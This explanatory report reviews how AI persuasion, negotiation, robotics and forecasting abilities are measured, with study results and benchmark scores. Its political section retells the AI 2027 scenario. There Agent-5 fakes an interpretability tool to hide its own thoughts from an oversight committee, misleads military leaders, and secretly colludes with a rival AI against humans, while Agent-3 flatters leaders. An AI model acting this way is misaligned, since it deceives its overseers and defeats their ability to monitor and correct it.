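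Both views are probably right, but about different people. Written tests exaggerate how much AI helps a beginner, while the Active Site trial probably understates how much current models could help a trained biologist. A laboratory trial with trained biologists would help settle the question, but nobody seems to have published one. Such a trial would be harder to run safely, because participants who already have the skills could learn something dangerous.

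Better trials would still leave much of the risk unmeasured. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm per year by multiplying three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from a success

Uplift trials mostly inform the second quantity. AI could also increase the first if more people attempt attacks they would once have thought beyond their ability. Anterola and colleagues were able to sketch the calculation for hacking, where attacks are common and there are estimates of the damage. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold.

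## How is political ability measured?

Politics is the broadest of the six categories and probably the least tested. It could mean changing voters' minds, persuading officials one at a time, negotiating, building coalitions, or planning strategy inside an institution. Researchers have studied voter persuasion in large experiments, but *AI 2027* relies mostly on the other four abilities. The definition of dangerous capabilities in Saeri and colleagues' expert survey similarly lists political strategy separately from persuasion and manipulation.

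### What the story needs from politics

*AI 2027* first depicts political skill in June 2027, when Agent-3 starts advising OpenBrain's leaders on dividing up resources and managing relations with the government. The leaders are sceptical at first, but rely on it more as its short-term advice turns out well. Agent-3 still tends to tell people what they want to hear, which makes it less useful for decisions whose results are hard to judge.

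The November 2027 chapter of AI 2027, "Superhuman Politicking", is about Agent-5 winning over a single committee. Agent-5 has OpenBrain's internal emails and messages, so it knows what the members worry about. It builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which works correctly in every test case but wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. AI 2027 calls this a fairly easy persuasion task, because the committee decided months earlier that things were probably fine, and because China is close behind.

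Agent-5 then advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, and trades favours among them. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. The two AIs also secretly agree to support each other against humans.

A test of mass persuasion would reveal little about whether an AI could do what Agent-5 does, because voters have little influence in this part of the story. Most Americans support talks with China about a pause, but the President continues the race. The story mentions one relevant measurement, a set of evaluations leaked in October 2027 that show "off-the-charts" persuasion abilities, but doesn't describe the tests.

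### How far can a conversation move opinion?

In a typical persuasion experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. A ten-point effect could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, so the effect doesn't measure how many people changed sides.

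*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind, involving 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. In a follow-up with an earlier group, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

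Choices between well-known candidates are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the American effect at two to three points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained a month later. The AI mostly shifted people who had opposed its candidate. According to the news service Science in Poland, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3.

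The effects were larger elsewhere. The Star's *Studies* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author of both papers, as saying that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their stated vote. In Massachusetts, a similar experiment moved opinion on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than ten points, probably because people had thought less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump.

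Researchers disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive than a single written message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (2025) found no significant difference either, but it included only seven results for single messages and five for conversations. The experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues was larger and is better evidence that conversation helps, at least with the models and issues it covered.

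### AI against expert persuaders

A score of 12 points is hard to interpret without a human baseline. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provided one by having people and AI models argue for the same ten British policies. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except for the random online workers, who could earn a £10 bonus.

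| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research; chose the issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
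| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points overall. The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment, which moved opinion by slightly more than that. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The newest models in the study were from the first half of 2026, so current ones may be stronger.

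Most of the AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Matching world-class debaters at their own pace is still impressive, but the AI's lead over them depends on a format that rewards fast writing. It might be smaller in a committee that meets weekly and has staff to check documents.

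The effects had also mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### What makes AI more persuasive, and less accurate?

In the 2025 study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether models are more persuasive when they tailor their arguments to each person. They gave models participants' starting opinions and, in some versions, details such as age and party. This made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. Agent-5 has years of its targets' private messages, a much richer source, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger gain from tailoring.

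Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in training compute added only about 1.6 points. Additional training after the main run could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by about three points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about six points to nine, level with the older GPT-4o, so people who want a persuasive AI don't need access to the largest models.

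Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence also made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. This instruction worked better than telling it to use storytelling or appeal to people's moral values. But the models that made the most claims also made more false ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% in the study.

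The false claims are probably a side effect of making so many claims, and don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. But participants were poor at noticing errors. In the 2026 contest with debaters, the share of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied.

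Distrust can weaken an AI's influence without removing it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the correction by 28%.

### Opinions and actions

Political power depends on what people do, which their opinions predict poorly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 people in the UK to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as signing a petition only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

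The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, or almost zero. With only 15 combinations, a moderate link could still exist. But instructing the AI to provide facts about the issue, which changed opinions most, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

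Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A test that measures only opinion can therefore miss an AI's ability to get supporters to act.

AI can also raise money. In the last of the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence. Professional canvassers, whose firm had collected money for the charity for seven years, raised it by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

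### Do paid online studies measure political power?

These experiments create unusually good conditions for persuasion. Participants are paid, and conversations in the contest with debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than most voters would spend discussing housing policy with a campaign's chatbot. No opponent replies to the AI, whereas voters in a real campaign also hear from rival campaigns, the news and their friends. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so they may have reacted differently from people who encounter such a system unexpectedly. None of the experiments recorded how participants actually voted.

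Officials also differ from survey participants in having advisers, long experience of lobbying and more to lose from a mistake. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The lead might be smaller still among specialists, but nobody in the study had an official's knowledge or responsibilities.

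People who take the results seriously reply that small effects can add up. Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising moves vote choices by less than one percentage point, yet campaigns spend heavily on it because some elections are close. A simple calculation shows how much reach matters:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × net share who switch × share of the effect that lasts

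Suppose a campaign's AI talks to 10% of voters, a net 3% of them switch to its candidate, and a third of the effect lasts until the election. The campaign gains 0.1 percentage points, or 10,000 votes in an election with ten million. Because each switch also takes a vote from the opponent, the gap between the two candidates changes by 20,000 votes. If only a seventh of the effect lasts, as in the longest follow-up, the gap changes by about 8,600. Either change could decide a very close election, but not most elections.

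Reach is the hardest of the three quantities for a campaign to control. A company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users has a big advantage in reach. If both sides use equally persuasive AI, their efforts may largely cancel out, but the developer could still influence the result by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Repeated conversations might also build up a larger effect or keep an old one from fading, but the experiments mostly measured single conversations, so they can't be used to tell whether this happens.

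### Negotiation and strategy

The best-known test of AI negotiation is the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and the rules don't force them to keep their promises. To win, a player usually needs allies and a good sense of when those allies will change sides.

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a system that combined a language model for writing messages with a program that predicted other players' moves and planned Cicero's. It played 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy against 82 people. Its average score was more than double the human average, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

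A Diplomacy score combines tactical and political skill, so that result doesn't show that Cicero was a good politician. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) studied further games and found that Cicero won mainly through better moves, while people remained better at deception and persuasion. To measure political skill, a tester has to examine the messages as well as the result. Cicero was also built only for Diplomacy, so its record is weak evidence about today's general-purpose models.

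Bargaining exercises are easier to score, because a tester can assign each outcome a value in advance. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition with well over 100,000 negotiations between AI agents that the entrants had designed. Warm agents tended to do better, and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. But the agents negotiated only with each other, so we can't tell from the results whether they would beat experienced human negotiators.

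These tests also set the number of parties, the rules and what counts as winning in advance. In a government or a company, political skill includes finding out who really makes a decision, or changing the rules so that someone else makes it.

### Campaigns and governments

Most evidence from real politics concerns how much people use AI rather than how well it performs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports, including a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. To estimate how many votes this gained, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters its AI contacted, then compare their behavior with that of the voters it didn't contact.

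A few candidates have promised to let AI make or shape their decisions. *Synthetic political actors* (2026) lists their results. AI Steve, a candidate represented by a chatbot, received 179 votes and came last of eight. Japan's Team Mirai, which grew out of a campaign for digital democracy, won 11 seats in the House of Representatives in 2026 with 3.8 million votes. We can't infer much about AI's political ability from this gap, because Team Mirai is a party of human politicians and its voters may have liked its people or its policies.

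Governments take advice from AI too. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, acknowledged in 2025 that he used chatbots for second opinions, which resembles Agent-3's early role in the story. But an official who consults a chatbot may ignore the answer or use it to support a decision they had already made, so to measure influence, researchers would need to know what the official would have done without the chatbot.

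### Which abilities have no accepted test?

Researchers have a well-established experimental method for measuring how well an AI changes voters' minds, but no agreed score at which an AI counts as dangerous. They test negotiation with games and bargaining exercises, but there is no standard test with a human baseline. There seems to be no accepted test for persuading officials, building coalitions or planning strategy inside institutions.

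These abilities are hard to test for practical reasons. There are few senior officials, and they are unlikely to let researchers randomly assign them an AI that tries to influence real decisions. Their decisions have many causes and can take months. An AI that is good at office politics may leave little evidence of what it did.

AI 2027 mentions one informal attempt to study persuasion of a single decision-maker, the AI Box experiment. One person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it, using only text. Some of the people playing the AI succeeded and others failed. These games show that some people can be persuaded, but they do not measure any AI system because humans play both roles.

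A simulated organisation could come closer to measuring political ability. Testers could give an AI a goal that several managers at a fictional company oppose, access to the company's emails, and a few weeks to win the managers over. Experienced people would play the managers, and testers could compare the AI's success with that of human professionals given the same goal. Making the managers' choices realistic would be difficult, because people who lose nothing by agreeing may be much easier to persuade than officials whose careers are at risk.

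## How is robotics measured?

Robotics combines three things that can advance separately: the software that controls a robot, the machine itself, and the number of machines built. The control software, which researchers call a policy, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Most robotics benchmarks compare policies on the same machine, so they don't measure improvements in motors and hands, or how many robots a factory can produce. *AI 2027* depends on all three, because its AI designs new robots, controls them and builds them by the million.

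### Why are robots harder to score than software?

A coding benchmark gives every model an identical copy of each problem, which is impossible with real robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains that testers have to recreate the lighting and object layout, and that two robots of the same type differ slightly from manufacture. Somebody also has to reset the scene after each attempt. Failures can be expensive too. When language models controlled real robots in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), unsafe movements damaged equipment.

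Human help can also turn a failure into a success, such as when a person frees a stuck gripper. A success rate therefore means little unless the testers state how often people stepped in.

Simulation avoids most of these problems, because a computer can reset a room exactly and run many attempts at once. But simulators don't fully reproduce physical contact, camera noise, or the small errors in a robot's movements. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 on real robots.

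### Household chores in simulation

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, policies control a simulated two-armed mobile robot in furnished houses. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. For each task, teams could train on 200 demonstrations in which a person operated the robot remotely.

The contest has two scores. Full success means the robot met every goal condition, and the Q-score is the share of conditions it met. For example, a robot that has to put four plates in a cupboard and close the door fails the task if it stores the plates but leaves the door open, with a Q-score of 0.8.

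The 2025 winner fully succeeded in 12.4% of attempts on hidden versions of the tasks, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. In 2026 the second-placed team reached 41.2%, with a Q-score of 0.615. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this entry, which came mainly from the Chinese company Intellifusion.

These two success rates aren't strictly comparable, because half of the 2026 tasks were new and the time limit fell from 2 to 1.5 times the average length of a human demonstration. The 2025 winners entered again and came ninth, which provides a rough check on whether the new tasks were easier. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that their trained policy's Q-score on the 50 old tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371. It scored 0.392 on all 100, so it must have averaged about 0.413 on the new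 ones. The new tasks were slightly easier for this policy, but the difference is far too small to explain a threefold rise in success.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports a higher figure of 45.4%. The team ran the test itself on the public versions of the tasks, which developers can study in advance, so the 41.2% on hidden versions is better evidence.

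Even on the hidden test of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), a policy can run up to 30 times slower than real time. The rules allow one second of computing per simulated step, and the simulator runs 30 steps for each second of activity. On the longest task, a policy has almost 11 hours to complete about 22 minutes of activity.

### Language models as robot controllers

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, but it can control a robot by choosing where each hand should go next, while ordinary software works out the joint movements. Zhang and colleagues tested it on all 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks with no robot-specific training. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, compared with 19.3% for the best of 40 policies trained to control robots. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% with the same controls. The comparison slightly favours the language models because they received written descriptions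 of the tasks and their scoring stages.

Astra's lead came from tasks that depend on understanding. It arranged the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no trained policy exceeded 5%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy. In one failed attempt, it knocked over the blocks it had already stacked while reaching for the next one.

The choice of benchmark matters as much in robotics as in the other categories. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra had a success rate of 57.1% on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, and 69.2% with ten times the budget. The best specialised policy in that comparison scored 42.9%. He et al. cite another result, in which an Astra-based system completed 37% of the BEHAVIOR tasks with one attempt each. The system took over 400 minutes on average to prepare for and attempt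 a task.

Slow thinking is a serious limitation for a robot. Larchenko and colleagues used Astra for 14 tasks on which their own policy was weak, which raised the average Q-score from 0.108 to 0.639. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than real time, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra was thinking, but a real pan would keep heating. The team chose many of these tasks because Astra had already done better on them in trials, so the gain overstates its usual advantage.

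One remedy is to let a fast policy handle most of the movement. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) combined Astra with π0.5, a 2025 policy from the company Physical Intelligence. π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the control steps, and Astra generated or corrected the rest. The combination scored higher than Astra alone at building a tower (64 points to 12) but lower at sorting objects from spoken-style instructions (38 to 60).

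### Tests on real robots

*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on the same 16 household tasks in simulation and on real robots, three times each. It grouped the tasks by how much control of physical contact they require.

| What the robot must do | Example | Success in simulation | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip an object and align it | Hang a hat on a rack | 66.7% | 80.0% |
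| Also control force | Pull a drawer out and push it back | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Also change its grip or contact partway through | Unscrew a bottle cap | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row covers only 12 real attempts, so the result is consistent with a true success rate as high as 22%. But the simulated results closely match the real ones, and both show a clear decline in success from easy to hard contact.

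In RoboArena, an evaluator at a participating university sets up any scene and task, then runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which. Conditions have to match only within each pair of runs, so policies can be compared across laboratories with different setups. The evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and chooses a winner. In the first study, Atreya and colleagues collected 612 such comparisons of seven policies at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm.

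A statistical model then converts the wins into a ranking. In its simplest form, each policy has a strength, *a* or *b*, and the chance that the first beats the second is:

P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

A policy rated one point higher than another beats it about 73% of the time. RoboArena's version also estimates how difficult each task is, because an impossible task that both policies fail can't show which is better. With the same number of trials, this method ranked the policies more accurately than a conventional fixed test. It only ranks policies relative to each other, so the top policy could still fail at most chores.

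The open design also made cheating possible. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered to evaluate policies but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. RoboArena now marks policies that have too few results.

Physical tests would matter less if simulators could predict their results, but researchers disagree about whether they can. *RoboWorld* (2026) presents a simulator learned from data, whose scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.99 with RoboArena's. NVIDIA also finds that rankings on its RoboLab benchmark closely track RoboArena's. But *AnyRank* (2026) tested a different learned simulator on seven policies and found a high correlation only when one particular policy was included. The simulator ranked the other six poorly. A single very weak policy can make a simulator look accurate, because almost any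 test will rank that policy last. Even a simulator that ranks every policy correctly may overstate their success rates.

### Homes, factories and human help

Few published tests put a robot in a home it has never seen. Meta built an apartment for the physical part of its contest for robots that fetch household objects. About 60 teams entered the simulated part, but the organisers tested only three of them in the apartment, and briefly.

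*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that its policy succeeded in 57.9% of attempts at 12 real tabletop tasks in five household settings, compared with 26.7% for π0.5. Each task was attempted 20 times. The developer was demonstrating its own product, and a robot that works at a prepared table may not work in an unfamiliar kitchen. The most interesting result came from a coffee-making task, where an added correction system completed a difficult step after 94 of 100 failures, while simply trying again worked 14 times.

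For a robot that works all day, the time between human interventions may be more informative than a success rate. The calculation is simple:

average time between interventions = running time / number of interventions

Testers have to decide what counts as an intervention. In *Habilis-β* (2026), researchers ran a humanoid robot continuously for an hour and counted both emergency stops and tasks it failed to finish in time. An hour is a short test, because even if a robot needs no help, the result is consistent with an average of only 20 minutes between interventions, at the 95% confidence level.

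Factories can also compare a robot's output with that of human workers. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) timed a soldering robot and human workers, then projected their output over an eight-hour shift. The robot took longer per item but was projected to overtake the workers after about an hour because it took no breaks. It still needed someone to load and remove materials every 12 to 15 minutes, and the projection leaves out the resulting pauses.

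Unlike the other tests, the number of units shipped measures production, but it doesn't measure ability. A company could ship a million robots that each repeat one movement. The total also depends on what counts as a robot. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the forecast of a million robots a month includes self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids.

### How fast could robots build more robots?

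*AI 2027* expects an independent robot economy to double in size about once a year, and faster while it can still buy what it needs from the human economy. The human economy doubles about every 20 years, though fast-growing countries such as China have sometimes doubled theirs in under ten. *AI 2027* argues that robots could do much better, based on how quickly car factories and living things reproduce their own weight.

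Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons of cars. The plant's own weight is estimated from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the plant's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons. By this estimate, the plant produces its own weight in cars in less than five months.

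The arithmetic is right, but a car plant doesn't make its own steel, batteries or chips. A robot economy would also have to reproduce the mines, steelworks, chip factories and power stations that supply the plant. At 1.5 million tons a year, the robot economy could double within a year only if the whole supply chain weighed at most about 2.5 times as much as the plant, or 3.6 times if every new part started producing immediately. The real ratio could easily be higher. Weight is also a crude measure, because a ton of chip-making equipment is much harder to produce than a ton of car, and a ton of concrete is much easier.

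Some plant and insect populations double in weeks, and bacteria in hours, so the paper suggests that robots might eventually do the same. It even describes artificial algae that double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. Living things prove that rapid self-copying is physically possible, but the fastest are tiny and build themselves from materials around them, while large animals take years to mature. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how fast an economy of factories could grow, and the paper stresses how hard all this is to predict.

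The production forecasts for 2028 depend more on converting existing factories than on robots building robots. *AI 2027* estimates that a tenth of US car factories could make 100,000 robots a month. At that rate, making a million a month would take the equivalent of the whole industry, and the slowdown ending reaches that number within months. Robots can be much lighter than cars, so the same factories might make more of them, but motors and hands could be harder to obtain than metal. The forecast therefore depends mostly on better management, because *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent AIs would make conversion about five times faster than in the Second World War by guiding every worker by phone and tracking every delivery.

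### Does the scenario overrate humanoid robots?

One reader objected that *AI 2027* focuses too much on humanoid robots, since billions of people can already follow instructions. The reader expected a fully automated economy to prefer other shapes, such as small bodies with long arms or four-legged machines with wheels. One author agreed that the story should have emphasized humanoids less, but still expected them to be useful because they can switch between many jobs and look after themselves. If a company could mass-produce only a few designs at first, a flexible one would be a sensible choice.

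The objection is strongest for the early part of the story, where people build the factories under an AI's direction. A robotics benchmark would not measure the AI's ability to direct them, which requires only a phone and a willing worker. Robots matter more later, because the supply of human workers grows slowly and people can refuse to work for an AI they distrust. To expand quickly or act independently, an AI would need another source of labour.

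The important question is then whether robots can replace themselves, whatever their shape. Another reader's condition was that 500 robots must build more than 500 others, along with the factory and its machines, before they wear out. If each robot lasts five years and the 500 build 200 a year, they easily pass the test by building 1,000 over their lifetime. But about 100 wear out each year, so the workforce grows by only 20% in the first year, and at that rate it takes almost four years to double. To double in one year, each robot would have to build 1.2 others a year, as well as its share of the mines and factories. A forecaster could track progress towards this by measuring the hours of human work that go into each new robot, including suppliers' work.

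## How is forecasting ability measured?

Testing a forecaster requires only questions about the future and time to wait for the answers. Researchers use forecasting to measure judgment under uncertainty, because a forecaster has to find evidence, decide how far to trust it and commit to a number. Developers also can't train a model on leaked answers, because nobody knows the answers when the model responds. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, gave this as an advantage of FutureEval, the benchmark it launched in February. Metaculus can also keep making the questions harder, which should prevent saturation.

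By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people on short-term questions about public events. Much less is known about the forecasting that matters in *AI 2027*, where AI advises leaders on what will happen if they choose one policy over another.

### The Brier score and calibration

One outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may have been bad or just unlucky, so testers average scores over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

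Brier score = (p − o)²

Under the Brier score, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by giving a probability they don't believe. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance and gives that number expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. If they answer 70% or 90% instead, they expect a worse score of 0.17. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

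Metaculus uses another proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. On the Brier score, the same loss would be 0.018. The two rules can therefore rank the same forecasters differently.

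A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which crowd forecasts were generally well calibrated, though with systematic bias in some important areas.

A good forecaster has to be calibrated and also give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In Metaculus' spring 2026 bot tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions had the answer "yes". A bot that answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.22, but useless for telling which events were more likely.

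### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Average scores are misleading when people answer different questions, because a forecaster who predicts only near-certainties will score better than a more skilled one who predicts close elections. Metaculus addresses this by comparing forecasters with others on the same question. Its peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. A hard question lowers everybody's log score, so its difficulty largely cancels out. Tournament rankings add up the peer scores, and a skipped question counts as zero.

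For two teams, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score based on the probability each gave to the outcome that occurred:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Suppose the bots give a bill a 70% chance of passing and the professionals give it 80%. If the bill passes, the bots score −13. If it fails, they score +41, because they gave failure a 30% chance and the professionals gave it 20%.

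ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, needs another method. Its human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The latest AI systems have answered entirely different questions, according to the Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The Institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score.

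Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half from databases of things like share prices and economic statistics. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score that the market price would have earned on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructs how the Institute turns the result into an index:

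index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score + average difficulty))

The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their market questions, and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, gives 0.0596. The square root is 0.244, which makes the index 75.6. A perfect forecaster would get 100, and someone guessing without information would get about 50.

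### Metaculus contests between AI and people

In Metaculus' most controlled contest, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on questions the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't qualify through lucky guesses on the questions that decide the contest. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days per question and could discuss their forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

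| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Roughly −6.6 to 6.1, calculated from the p-value |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the eventual outcome a 60% chance, the bots typically gave it about 49%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%. These scores are averages, so they don't show how often each side did better. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

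The summer result is too close to show which team is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, so a gap at least this large would be very likely even if the teams were equally good. The improvement since spring could also be due to chance, but the improvement since mid-2025 is much too large for chance to explain.

The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

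The Metaculus Cup is open to anybody, though bots can't win prizes. On 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won it before. The Cup is a less strict test than the contest with professionals, because entrants choose how many questions to answer and rank lower if they skip some. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own simple bots came 33rd in the spring Cup, ahead of about 97% of the 1,130 human entrants. But it also ranked 33rd against only the 54 people who answered most of the questions.

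The top two systems in September beat the committed forecasters, but Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes results like these as closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so this caution runs against the author's interest.

### ForecastBench and the market price

On 11 August 2026, a system from Cassi, a British start-up, scored 76.6 on ForecastBench's market questions, one point above the superforecasters. It had first overtaken them in late June. AI had caught up with the superforecasters on database questions in May, and 17 submissions ranked above them by July on a provisional leaderboard for those questions alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds the overall results more consistent with a tie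 than with an AI lead. The institute had earlier extrapolated that the tie would come in November.

The human data in this comparison are weak. Only 39 superforecasters took part, on a single day in 2024, and 57 of their market questions have been settled. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. But the comparison also favours the humans in one respect. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the human score is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of its members. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

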